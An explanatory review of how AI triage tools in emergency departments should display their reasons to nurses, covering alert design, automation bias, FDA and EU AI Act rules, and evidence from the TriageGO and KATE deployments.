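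That is a drawback for a tool meant to catch undertriage. Still, asking for the nurse's level first seems the better default. The nurse has to enter a level anyway, so it adds no step, and the department gets a record of what the nurse thought before seeing the model's answer. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) describes an experiment in *Nature Medicine* in which people relied on the AI more when they saw explanations before forming their own view. This supports asking the nurse first, though the experiment concerned diagnosis from images. The exception is a patient who may need a lifesaving intervention. If the first vital signs suggest level 1, the warning should appear without the nurse having to enter a level first.

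### Every patient, or only when nurse and model disagree

Showing the findings for every patient lets the nurse learn how the model tends to score patients, including its mistakes on easy cases. It also takes reading time on every patient, though the nurse and the model would have rated most of them the same. Alerts that appear only on disagreement save that time and show the reasons when the nurse has a disagreement to resolve.

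"Disagreement" needs a narrow definition, however. If a department used a model like the Korean XGBoost one and sent an alert for every mismatch, about one patient in three would trigger an alert. Many of those alerts would concern levels 4 and 5, where the difference hardly affects safety. A team could instead send alerts only when the model recommends a more urgent level than the nurse, or only when the difference crosses the line between levels 2 and 3. The first rule ignores overtriage, which lengthens stays and fills beds, so it suits a department that mainly wants to find sick patients in the waiting room better than one that mainly wants to reduce crowding.

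Showing reasons only when the model's score differs from the nurse's can also hide poor reasoning. In the earlier example of the 28-year-old with a possible ectopic pregnancy, the hypothetical model recommended level 3. If the nurse had also chosen level 3, the tool would have shown nothing. A display for every patient would have listed "age 28, temperature 36.7°C", and an alert nurse might have noticed how poor those reasons were. The list might equally have reassured the nurse, so this is not a strong argument for showing everything, but a nurse should be able to open the reasons for any patient. The screen should also distinguish "checked, no difference" from "not checked", because a failed network connection would otherwise look the same as a matching score.

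### Interrupting the nurse

An interrupting alert blocks the screen until the nurse responds, while a passive one appears beside the record, where the nurse can ignore it. Nurses have reason to dislike interrupting alerts. For *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 triage nurses, 10 of whom had used an AI triage system, at two Shanghai hospitals. One nurse described window after window popping up while entering a single patient's details, and said five or six more patients had joined the line by the end.

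Clinicians may leave a passive notice until they reach a natural pause. Wallstén, Axton and colleagues (2023), in *Design for Integrating Explainable AI for Dynamic Risk Prediction*, tested a tablet prototype with seven Swedish ambulance clinicians on two invented trauma patients. A notice appeared when the software had a new risk prediction, and the clinician could open a panel with the reasons. Most finished entering everything on the page before looking. The delay did no harm in the test, but the prediction was easy to postpone, and a nurse at a busy desk may send the patient to the waiting room before looking at it.

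The best time to interrupt the nurse is probably when they save the acuity level. They have finished typing and the patient is still at the desk, so they can repeat a measurement or ask another question. One interruption at that point seems defensible if the AI score differs from the nurse's level enough to change how soon a doctor sees the patient. Less urgent information can appear on the screen without interrupting the nurse.

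### A level with reasons, or reasons alone

Some designers would show only the important findings, without a recommended level, so that the nurse has to weigh them. The trauma experiment tested roughly this choice. With findings plus recommendations, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times the odds with no AI support (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). With findings alone, they were 1.26 times as high (0.79 to 1.98), which is compatible with no benefit. The direct comparison between the two displays was also inconclusive (odds ratio 1.44, 0.96 to 2.14), so the experiment doesn't show that adding a recommendation helps.

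Chance or differences between the cases may account for some of the apparent benefit of the recommendations. The two displays worked the same way until the narrator finished, so a recommendation couldn't have improved answers chosen during the narration. Yet the final answers that clinicians chose during the narration were correct 64% of the time in cases that later got a recommendation, compared with 55% with findings alone and 56% with no AI. This count excludes some wrong early answers because clinicians later changed them, but changes were so rare that they probably explain only part of the gap.

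The clinicians' comments are more useful for design. In earlier interviews, Mastrianni and colleagues showed mock-ups to nine emergency physicians, and one of them said of a "medium risk" label, "is it recommended, or is it not?" A nurse with a line of patients would probably react the same way to highlighted findings with no acuity level. After the experiment, participants worried that recommendations could cause bias and overreliance, but they tended to regard the collected findings as objective. Only a few recognized that a display can emphasize the wrong finding. Choosing what to highlight is a form of advice, and clinicians may examine it less carefully because it doesn't look like advice.

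Leaving out the level also makes model errors harder to catch. A nurse who sees "level 3" beside "age 28, temperature 36.7°C" can judge whether those facts support the level, but if she sees only the facts, she has no level to check.

The opposite option is to show the acuity level without reasons. HospiMedica reports that clinicians in the *Nature Medicine* experiment did best with only the model's prediction, and that people often found vague explanations more convincing than specific ones. This is a serious challenge to showing highlights at all. However, a triage nurse can check "respiratory rate 24" by counting breaths, while a general account of why an image looks suspicious gives a clinician little to check. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against general explanatory prose than against specific findings with their values.

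### What nurses want from the reasons

One of the Shanghai nurses told Mao and colleagues that the problem was a lack of knowledge about how AI reached its judgments, not an unwillingness to trust it. A larger survey by Jiang, Kong and colleagues (2026), *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention*, fits with this. It covered 162 triage nurses in nine Shanghai departments, all of whom had used the same AI triage system for at least three months. Nurses who found the system's reasons clearer had a better opinion of it. Each additional standard deviation in a nurse's rating of the explanations went with an attitude 0.39 standard deviations more favorable, with the other factors held constant.

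How well the system suited triage work had a stronger association (0.48). Feeling safe to question or override the system without blame also had a stronger association, but only very slightly (0.40). All the answers came from one questionnaire, so nurses who already liked the system may have rated everything about it highly. Even so, the result suggests that good highlights will not make up for a tool that slows the nurse down or whose output management treats as the correct answer.

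Several of the Shanghai nurses in the interviews wanted to know who would be responsible if they followed the system and a patient was harmed. In *Artificial intelligence in emergency department triage* (2026), a survey of 151 medical and technical professionals, the medical respondents with moderate views of AI had few concerns apart from liability. The enthusiastic technical respondents worried more about explanations. Most of the medical respondents were still students, so this is weak evidence about nurses, but developers should not assume that their own interest in how a model works is widely shared.

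Butler, Doubleday and colleagues (2025), in *Be Really Careful about That*, showed prototype displays of a deterioration score to eight nurses and seven physicians. One physician assumed that the listed findings showed what to worry about, and said that a label such as "if you want to know why this score is three, click here" would have changed that interpretation. A heading can make clear whether the findings explain the model's score ("Raised the score") or remind the nurse about the patient ("Check before leaving triage").

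### How many findings, and in what form

In the same interviews, one physician asked what anyone was supposed to do about the chloride at the bottom of a long list. A list can also be too short. In Wallstén and colleagues' test, some ambulance clinicians trusted the prediction less because it seemed to use too few factors. The developers' earlier work had found that five to seven inputs were enough for good accuracy, so the clinicians may have been wrong about the model, but they had no way to know that.

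One way to set the number of findings is to show enough to cover most of the score. In the three-finding example from the previous section, oxygen alone covers 45% of the score, and oxygen and heart rate together cover 82%. A rule such as "show findings until they cover three quarters of the score, up to four findings" would list both. If the top four cover less than that, the screen can add "and several smaller factors" so the nurse knows the list is only part of the explanation.

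Nurses probably don't need to see exact attributions. One physician whom Butler and colleagues interviewed thought "moderate" and "high" contributions were enough for most people. Explanation methods often disagree about the order of the top three findings, so showing them as an unnumbered group is also more accurate than ranking them.

Whether to use a chart or words is less clear. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) asked 15 German cardiovascular clinicians, two of them nurses, to compare three explanations of one patient's heart-failure risk: a SHAP bar chart, a table of changes that would have altered the prediction, and a rule listing the conditions that led to it. Twelve ranked the SHAP chart first, mostly because the bars and colors gave a quick overview. But several did not understand the axis until the interviewer explained it, and one cardiologist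 did not know what a SHAP value was. The interviews also lasted about half an hour, without the time pressure of triage. A short list of findings with their values avoids the axis problem and suits a triage desk better, and nurses who want a chart can tap to open one.

### Ranges, opposing findings, gaps and doubt

A heart failure nurse in Haas and colleagues' study said the chart would be complete if it included normal ranges. With these ranges, triage nurses can see at once which highlighted values are abnormal, and can spot the odd case where a normal value raised the score. But the range has to suit the patient. Showing "91% (normal 95 to 100%)" would be misleading for the woman with the cat bite.

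Hospital record systems already use color and bold type to mark abnormal results. If red also marked findings that raised the score, a normal diastolic pressure that counted toward admission would appear in red, and the nurse would take it for an abnormal one. Butler and colleagues' paper takes its title from a physician's warning about this problem. The simplest solution is to keep the hospital's colors for abnormal values and use words for the model's reasons.

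Findings that lowered the score also belong on the screen. Suppose a fast pulse adds 12 points of risk and the patient's youth takes away 10. The score barely moves, so a list of only the findings that raised it would make no sense to the nurse. More importantly, when a model underestimates a patient's risk, the mistake may lie in the findings that lowered the score. Wallstén and colleagues' prototype had separate rows for findings that pointed toward and away from a serious condition. Some clinicians had trouble telling the rows apart at first, so each row needs a plain label.

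Missing measurements are among the most useful things a display can show. The same prototype listed the most important ones at the bottom of its panel, with a place to enter them, and the clinicians welcomed the list as a reminder. Mastrianni and colleagues left anything the team had not yet collected out of their own display, and later decided that they should have shown what was missing. They also suggest telling clinicians how likely a missing item is to change the recommendation. This is easy to compute for a triage model. If blood pressure is missing, for example, the software can try a range of plausible values and check whether the acuity level changes. If it never does, the nurse can leave the measurement for later.

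Uncertainty is the hardest item to put into a few words because it can mean either the patient's risk, such as a 10% risk of intensive care, or how far to trust that estimate. The second depends on whether the model's training data included many similar patients and whether the model has all of this patient's readings. The ambulance prototype showed its confidence on a five-point scale, but a nurse could easily read "confidence 4 out of 5" as a risk of 80%. It is clearer to state the source of the doubt, such as "blood pressure missing" or "close to the line between levels 2 and 3", and to give the risk as a count of past patients.

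### Why acceptance is not accuracy

Designers often compare displays by how much clinicians like them or follow them. The usual measure of following is weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

A 2025 experiment in the journal *npj Digital Medicine* compared three formats with 63 doctors, 14 of them in emergency departments. The formats were the model's result alone, the result with SHAP values, and the result with SHAP values and a clinical interpretation. Among the emergency doctors, the average weight of advice rose from 0.43 to 0.69 to 0.83. Among surgical doctors it rose from 0.48 to 0.50 to 0.58, an increase that could easily be due to chance. For the whole group, usability ratings rose from 60 to 69 to 73 out of 100, and trust and satisfaction also rose.

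The third format's higher weight of advice doesn't show that it is the best, because the weight is the same whether following the model makes a doctor more or less accurate. Suppose a doctor first puts a patient's risk at 10% and the model puts it at 20%. With a weight of 0.43 the doctor ends at 14.3%, and with 0.83 at 18.3%. The richer display cuts the doctor's error from 5.7 points to 1.7 if the true risk is 20%, but raises it from 4.3 points to 8.3 if the true risk is 10%.

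Following the model more often helps only if the model is usually better than the clinician when they disagree. The reasons themselves add something only if they increase acceptance of correct advice more than acceptance of wrong advice. We cannot tell from the experiment's ratings and weights of advice whether they did. A fluent clinical interpretation could plausibly make both kinds of advice more convincing.

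Orlowska's thesis describes a model that sorted COVID-19 patients into those who needed a hospital bed and those who could go home. Ten clinicians followed its advice 86% of the time, although it was right in only 50% of the cases. Even if they accepted every correct classification, they must also have accepted about 72% of the wrong ones. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, from the same project, compared SHAP with two other kinds of explanation. Clinicians favored SHAP because it seemed simple, but a format's popularity evidently does not stop clinicians from following a bad model.

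Advice that clinicians rarely accept can still improve their decisions. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on* (2024) describes an experiment in which British general practitioners first judged whether to refer a patient, then saw a cancer risk prediction and could revise their answer. Their inclination to refer shifted 26% of the time and they reversed their decision only 3% of the time, but the changed decisions were closer to clinical guidelines. A department that uses an AI score as a second check on experienced nurses may likewise want it to change only a few decisions, as long as those changes are improvements.

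### A sample screen

The screen below appears after the nurse enters level 3 for the 72-year-old with the cat bite and presses "save". The model's behavior and the count of past patients are invented.

| What the screen shows | Why |
|---|---|
| "You entered level 3. Consider level 2." | The nurse has already made an independent judgment, and the difference crosses the line that most affects her wait. "Consider" leaves the decision with the nurse. |
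| "Raised the score: respiratory rate 24 (high), heart rate 105 (high), oxygen saturation 91% on oxygen (her usual is 90 to 91%)." | These three findings moved the model most. The nurse can dismiss the oxygen reading and still see two reasons to look again. |
| "Lowered the score: temperature 37.5°C." | The model treated the lack of a high fever as reassuring, and a nurse may know better. |
| "From her record, not part of the score: inhaled steroid every day." | Steroids can mute the signs of sepsis. The separate heading keeps a useful reminder out of the list of the model's reasons. |
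| "Not recorded: blood pressure. A normal reading would not change the recommendation." | The nurse learns that a measurement is missing, and that there is no need to wait for it before deciding. |
| "Of 100 past patients with similar scores, about 6 needed intensive care or died." | The number shows that the recommendation is a reason for caution, and that most patients like her will not become critically ill. |
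| Three buttons of equal size: "Change to level 2", "Keep level 3", "Correct a reading" | Any of the three could be right, so the design should not make agreement the easiest choice. |

Her age is not shown because the software compares her with other patients in their seventies, which leaves age with almost no attribution. The words "possible sepsis" are not shown either. They might well persuade more nurses to choose level 2, the correct level according to the handbook, but this model predicts intensive care, surgery, admission and death, and has no basis for naming a diagnosis.

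## What American and European rules ask of the display

In the United States, decision-support software can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if clinicians can review the basis of its recommendations. A triage tool probably doesn't qualify, because the nurse has too little time for that review. The European Union's AI Act classifies emergency triage as a high-risk use, and most of the resulting duties begin on 2 December 2027.

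### The American exemption

Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and software must meet all four conditions to qualify. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explains how it interprets them in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance dated 29 January 2026. The table applies that guidance to a triage tool with highlights. The verdicts are inferences, since none of the FDA's examples is an emergency department acuity score.

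| The software must | Does a triage tool pass? |
|---|---|
| Not analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from measuring equipment | Yes, if it uses vital signs taken once at the desk |
| Display or analyze medical information | Probably, if it uses age, symptoms, vital signs and history |
| Support a health professional's decision without directing it | Doubtful, because it recommends a single level |
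| Let the professional review the basis independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendation | Probably not, because the decision is urgent |

The FDA counts hourly oxygen and heart rate readings as a pattern, but generally not routine vital signs from one visit. A tool could therefore pass the first test at the triage desk but fail it once the department uses the tool to rescore patients in the waiting room every hour.

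For the second condition, the FDA expects well-accepted sources to support an input's relevance to patient care. The three-site Mayo model used the hospital the patient came to as an input, which would be hard to defend by that standard.

Under the third condition, the FDA accepts a list of options but not a specific output or directive. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. This policy may not help a tool that recommends level 2 for the woman with the cat bite, since the vendor would have to argue that level 3 was clinically inappropriate. Registered nurses count as health professionals, but patients do not, so a kiosk that gave its recommendations directly to patients would be a device.

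### Why urgency matters

Highlights seem designed to meet the fourth condition. But the FDA does not accept that software used for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet it, because the clinician is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for its recommendation.

The FDA's reason for the rule is automation bias, or relying too much on an automated suggestion. The agency distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because no prompt appeared. At triage, a nurse could accept a mistaken level 3 score, or leave a patient at level 3 because the software sent no alert. The FDA holds that urgency makes both errors more likely because it leaves less time to consider other information. Its only citation for this claim is a 2004 paper from an aeronautics conference, so the FDA bases the rule more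 on a plausible argument than on evidence from nurses.

The FDA gives no number of minutes that makes a decision time-critical, but its examples suggest where triage falls:

- **Heart risk.** The agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that predicts future cardiovascular events from a few ordinary findings. If the software predicts an event in the next 24 hours, it is a device.
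- **Back pain.** The same leniency covers software that chooses a care pathway for chronic low back pain. It does not cover acute back pain from an injury, where the patient may need immediate treatment.
- **Sepsis and stroke.** Software that analyzes a patient's record and sends an alert for sepsis is a device. So is software that advises whether a stroke patient should move to a specialist hospital.

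An acuity model that predicts intensive care admission or death, and helps decide how long a patient waits, looks much more like the second half of each of the first two examples. A tool that only sorted stable patients between levels 4 and 5 would have a better case.

Under the FDA's reading of the exemption, a triage tool can still be sold, but device requirements apply, which can include FDA clearance or approval before sale. The guidance is nonbinding, and the exemption as Congress wrote it does not mention urgency, so a vendor could dispute that reading. A buyer can ask whether the tool has clearance and, if not, why the vendor thinks a triage nurse has time to review its reasons.

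### What the FDA changed in 2026

On 6 January 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on clinical decision support software. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics had argued that some of the earlier version's conditions had no basis in the statute. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that it is unusual for the agency to make more than minor changes without seeking public comment, as it did here.

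The leniency toward single recommendations was new, and so was the FDA's treatment of urgency. In 2022, according to a summary in the National Law Review, the agency considered time-critical decisions under the third condition, as a sign that software was directing the clinician. It now considers them under the fourth, as a reason the clinician cannot review the basis for a recommendation. The 29 January version only removed leftover references to the old arrangement, and several examples still cite both conditions.

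The result is much the same for a triage vendor, because the leniency applies only to software that meets the other conditions. A tool that fails the urgency condition can't use it.

### What counts as showing the basis

The FDA's recommendations for the fourth condition are a useful specification for a triage display, even if the tool turns out to be a device. The software or its labeling should identify the intended users and patients, list the inputs and explain how to obtain them. It should also describe in plain language how the developers built the model, whose data they used and how well it performed in validation. The output should include relevant facts about the individual patient and anything missing or unexpected. The agency also warns against information overload and suggests putting the information most relevant to the decision first, with more detail available as needed.

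The sample screen for the cat-bite patient covers the patient-specific information fairly well, including the fact that blood pressure is missing. It doesn't cover the training data or validation, which could go behind a link or in the labeling.

One FDA example comes close to requiring highlights. In it, software trained on a large dataset suggests follow-up after a mammogram, with no time pressure. The software still fails the fourth condition because it does not adequately disclose its inputs, leaves out important details of the data, and gives the clinician no way to understand "the key variables that influenced the recommendations".

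The FDA does not set a test for whether the displayed variables are the ones that influenced the score. A fluent paragraph from a language model might seem to give a sufficient basis for the score while omitting the variables that influenced it. The agency does say that clinicians should be able to understand how the logic applied to the patient, so a list that doesn't reflect what influenced the score would arguably fall short, but someone would have to test the software to detect the mismatch.

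### Emergency triage in the EU AI Act

The AI Act puts more duties on systems it classes as high-risk. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur describes two routes into that class in *High-risk AI systems*. One covers AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, if EU law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. The other covers the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III. Point 5(d) of that annex (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" alongside software that classifies emergency calls or sets priorities for dispatching ambulances.

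An acuity model used as a second check does not seem to qualify for the exemption in Article 6(3). The article exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, including those meant to improve the result of a completed human activity, and a vendor might argue that a second check is less risky because the nurse decides first. But the exemption does not cover systems that profile people, and EU data protection law defines profiling to include automated predictions about a person's health, which an acuity model makes.

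Adding a triage score to a larger product may make the whole product high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), several AI systems can count as one, and if one module has an Annex III use, the whole system is high-risk, according to Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare*. A suite that combined acuity scores, bed forecasts and a language model that writes explanations could fall under this rule. The Commission published the draft for consultation, so the rule is not settled law.

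For the display, four articles matter most:

- **Transparency.** Under Article 13, developers must make the system transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Their instructions must cover accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, what the system can provide to explain its output. The article does not prescribe highlights or any particular attribution method.
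- **Human oversight.** Under Article 14, the design must let the people overseeing the system understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. A "Keep level 3" button provides part of this.
- **The hospital's duties.** Under Article 26, the hospital must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also tell patients that it uses a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them.
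- **Explanation to the patient.** Under Article 86, people can ask for an explanation of a decision based on the system's output if it significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The hospital must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

The authority that Article 26 requires has to be real in practice. A nurse whose manager treats every override as a mistake hardly has that authority, even with an override button.

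A printout of the highlights would not satisfy Article 86. Suppose the woman with the cat bite waits for hours at level 3 and develops sepsis. The highlights would show why the model gave its score, but she would also need to know what the nurse saw and why the nurse chose level 3. If the software recommended level 2 and the nurse overrode it, the hospital might argue that it did not base the decision on the output. In either case, the hospital needs a record of the screen the nurse saw to answer accurately, because a later version of the model may produce different reasons.

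### When the European duties begin

The high-risk duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

Under the amended Article 113, the duties apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A triage tool that is also a medical device could belong to both groups. Its developer would be wise to plan for the earlier date, because Annex III lists triage systems whether or not they are medical devices.

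It is less clear whether Article 86, which gives patients a right to an explanation, already applies to triage tools. The postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which include Articles 6, 13, 14 and 26. Article 86 is in another chapter, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But it concerns only high-risk systems, and the article that classes systems as high-risk does not apply to triage tools until December 2027. A hospital that already uses such a tool should probably be ready to answer a patient's request for an explanation now, rather than rely on the delay.

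### American disclosure rules end on 28 December

The United States also has a disclosure rule for predictive tools in electronic health records, but it will end soon. The rule is part of a certification program run by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). Since January 2025, certified record software that offers a predictive tool has had to give users 31 "source attributes", including who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, training data, performance and known risks. These attributes describe the tool in general, so the rule has never required a reason for an individual patient's score.

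ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), often called HTI-5, finalized the removal of this requirement in October 2026. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. The disclosure requirement is therefore still in force in early December, but a hospital choosing a tool now should not rely on it.

Nonalgorithmic's commentary on the change, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), reports the agency's reasons: clinicians rarely opened this information during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some pointed out that the information's main readers were hospital staff who buy tools and oversee their safety.

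On triage, those commenters have the better argument. A buyer needs to know whether the model uses the nurse's own ESI level or was trained on patients unlike the hospital's, even though no nurse will read about training data with a patient at the desk. ONC also told clinicians in *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) that the information could help them comply with the nondiscrimination rule, which remains in place. Hospitals can still get this information by making it a condition of purchase, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, and by requiring an update whenever the vendor changes the model.

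### Can a nurse who sees the basis judge it?

These rules rest on the assumption that a trained user who sees the basis of a recommendation can judge it. The FDA reasons that professionals can compare the recommendation with their own knowledge, and can judge from the training data whether the model suits their patients. The preamble to the AI Act presents transparency as an answer to the opacity of complex systems. ONC introduced the source attributes so that users could judge for themselves whether a tool was fair, valid and safe, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

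The assumption is reasonable when the error is in a fact the nurse can check, such as a bad oxygen reading. It is much weaker when the facts are true but the model has weighed them badly, as with the 34-year-old with abdominal pain. It also fails if the list does not reflect what produced the score. Experiments have often found that explanations do not stop clinicians from following wrong scores.

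ONC found that clinicians rarely opened the source attributes, which shows that disclosure does little if nobody reads it. But source attributes give general information about a model, so this is weaker evidence against displaying three findings beside an acuity level.

People can overrule software when review is their main task. Nonalgorithmic describes a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, which rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. Unlike triage nurses, those clinicians presumably had time to read the files, and the figures do not show whether seeing the AI's reasons helped.

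If this assumption is wrong, the consequences differ between the two systems. In the EU, the nurse's oversight comes on top of other duties, including risk management and registration. In the United States, a clinician's ability to review the basis for the software's recommendations can exempt it from FDA device oversight. If clinicians can't judge that basis, an exempt tool may have no effective outside check. The FDA reduces this danger at triage, where the nurse has little time to find a mistake, by excluding urgent decisions from the exemption.

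## Whether these displays catch findings nurses have missed

In a deployment covering 174,648 emergency visits, triage nurses with an AI second check gave urgent levels to slightly more of the patients who turned out to need critical care. But the screen showed both a recommended level and the reasons for it, and the recommendation alone could have produced the whole improvement. No published trial appears to have tested the reasons separately, so the evidence that they help nurses catch missed findings is indirect.

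### What a catch requires

A highlight helps a nurse catch a missed finding only if several steps happen in order. The table shows these steps for the woman with the infected cat bite, whose fast breathing the nurse has attributed to her lung disease.

| Link in the chain | In her case | How it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Someone records the finding | The nurse counts 24 breaths a minute and enters the number | The nurse guesses 18, or leaves the box blank |
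| The nurse gives it too little weight | The nurse blames COPD and enters level 3 | The nurse has already weighed it properly, so there is nothing to catch |
| The model uses it | The fast breathing raises the score enough to change the recommended level | The model has learned to expect fast breathing in people with COPD |
| The screen shows it | The list includes "respiratory rate 24" | Three other findings have larger attributions, and the list stops at three |
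| The nurse notices it | The nurse reads the list while the patient is still at the desk | Six people are in line, and the nurse closes the window |
| The level changes | The nurse moves her to level 2 | The nurse still thinks it is her lungs |
| The patient is better off | A doctor starts antibiotics sooner | Every bed is full, and she waits just as long |

Small losses at each link add up. If nurses gave too little weight to an important finding in 100 patients, and each of the other six links held 80% of the time, only about 26 of those patients would be better off. The 80% figure is invented but fairly generous.

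Software is least able to help with findings that nobody records, such as a patient's gray face. Hong, Crowder and colleagues reviewed 40 studies for *AI-enabled decision support systems for patient triage* and concluded that AI's inability to measure non-verbal cues is a major barrier to clinicians' trust.

Nurses can also miss a recorded finding because they never saw it or because they discounted it. A highlight gives new information to a nurse who never took in a reading or never opened an old record. It adds little for the nurse with the cat-bite patient, who already knows about the 24 breaths a minute and attributes them to COPD. She might change her mind if she sees that the software has COPD on record and still recommends level 2, so in a case like hers, the recommendation probably has more influence than the highlight.

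It is hard to say how common each kind of miss is. *Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments (RemEDy)*, the protocol for a project meant to use AI and real-time evaluation, says that research has concentrated on triage scales and neglected the biases and habits of the people who use them.

The model also has to add something to the nurse's judgment, and there is reasonable evidence that it can. At six Mount Sinai emergency departments in New York, triage nurses correctly predicted 64.8% of hospital admissions and a model predicted 70.8%, according to epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025). Adding the nurses' predictions to the model's did not improve the result, but the model already included some of their judgment because it used the ESI level they had assigned. The predictions were also about admission rather than urgency, and a patient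 can need a hospital bed without needing a doctor at once.

To see directly whether a display caught a finding the nurse had missed, a researcher would need the acuity level the nurse assigned before seeing the display, the findings it showed, the level the nurse assigned afterwards and the patient's outcome. None of the deployments below has all four in its published data.

### TriageGO at three departments

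The best evidence from triage in practice is a 2025 study of TriageGO by Taylor and colleagues in *NEJM AI*. Three departments of one health system in the northeastern United States adopted the tool at different times between May 2021 and April 2023. The researchers compared the 180 days before each start date with the 180 days after it. According to the news report *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), nurses marked whether they agreed with the tool's recommended level and assigned their own.

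Before they had the tool, nurses gave level 1 or 2 to 78.8% of the patients who later died in hospital or went to intensive care. Afterwards the figure was 83.1%.

Suppose that 30 of every 1,000 arrivals need critical care. Nurses would have given an urgent level to 23.6 of them before and 24.9 after, a gain of about 1.3 patients. About five of the 30 would still be at level 3 or below. A department with 160 arrivals a day, roughly the average for these three, would identify one more critically ill patient about every five days.

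The gain is small but worth having, especially as nurses did not achieve it by rating more patients as urgent. Based on the visit counts Levin and colleagues give for the same deployment, the share of all patients at level 1 or 2 fell from 27.3% to 24.9%.

Patients who needed emergency surgery saw no similar gain. This may be because the best sign of a surgical emergency is often a hard, tender abdomen, and TriageGO's inputs don't include what the nurse feels when pressing on it.

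Most of the change was at the low-urgency end of the scale. The share of patients at level 4 or 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, while the share at level 3 fell from 48.8% to 39.7%. Some of this probably reflects a different definition of low urgency. Under the ESI handbook, a patient who will need blood tests and a CT scan is level 3, but TriageGO assigns levels 3 to 5 by the chance of admission, so it can recommend level 4 for the same patient. This may be a sensible way to run a department, but it has little to do with catching findings that nurses missed.

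The same caution applies to the time savings. The median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes, and the researchers attributed 15.6 of those 19 minutes to the tool after adjusting for other factors. Patients bound for critical care got there more than two hours sooner, according to the news report. Catching patients whom nurses would have missed can't explain much of that difference. Triage identified about 43 more of every 1,000 patients who needed critical care, so if two hours is the average saving, each of those 43 would have had to arrive nearly two days sooner to account for it. More likely, beds opened up because more low-acuity patients went to fast-track areas, or something else changed at the hospital.

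The season did change. At a department that started in May 2021 or April 2023, the "before" period covers the winter and the "after" period covers the summer, and the earlier of those winters was in the middle of the COVID-19 pandemic. Levin and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured differences may have contributed to the results. Taylor and colleagues also did not establish whether better triage improved patients' health.

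Even a perfect before-and-after comparison could not have separated the effect of the highlights from that of the recommendation, because nurses started seeing both on the same day. They also had to start marking whether they agreed, which may have made some of them think more carefully regardless of what the screen showed. And because nurses saw the recommendation before choosing a level, nobody knows what they would have chosen without it. The researchers therefore can't identify any patient whose level changed because of a highlight.

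Taylor and colleagues also compared the nurses with each other. Those who often agreed with the tool generally did better than the model alone, and those who seldom agreed did worse than the model. A nurse who is good at triage will often choose the same level as a good model without being influenced by it, and the researchers write that the first group may have "possessed greater clinical acumen independent of the CDS" (their abbreviation for the tool). The comparison therefore doesn't show that nurses should agree more often. To do better than the model, the first group must also have disagreed with it in cases where it was wrong, and a rule to agree more often would discourage that.

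The maker of the tool was closely involved in this research. *Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence* (Hinson, Levin and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper, lists three of the main study's researchers as affiliated with Beckman Coulter Diagnostics, which makes TriageGO. Two of them led the companion paper's data analysis. That paper had no research grant, and the investigators did the work as part of their jobs. This doesn't make the results wrong, but a buyer should want to see them repeated by researchers independent of the company.

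### KATE against expert reviewers

KATE's most impressive figures come from old records. In *Improving Emergency Department ESI Acuity Assignment Using Machine Learning*, Ivanov, Wolf and colleagues (2020) had three clinicians settle on the correct ESI level for a random sample of 800 visits to two US hospitals. They dropped 71 visits because the notes had too little information or the clinicians could not agree. On the other 729, KATE chose the correct level 75.9% of the time, compared with 59.8% for the nurses on duty. At the boundary between levels 2 and 3, KATE was right 80% of the time and the nurses 41.4%. KATE also overtriaged slightly fewer level 3 patients than the nurses (6.9% against 7.9%), so it wasn't simply recommending level 2 for every borderline patient.

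These results cover only the model's own performance, because the nurses never saw KATE's recommendations. Mednition, which makes KATE, paid for the study and employed or contracted all but one of the authors.

The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the nurses. The clinicians who set the correct levels had only the written record, so a nurse who chose level 2 because a patient looked terrible, but didn't write that down, was probably counted as wrong. The study's experts reviewed 19,652 of the records used to train KATE, changed the level in 11,682 of them, and apparently also set the test answers, so KATE could learn their habits as well as the triage scale. The dropped visits included some with missing vital signs or no stated reason for coming, where a second check would have the least information.

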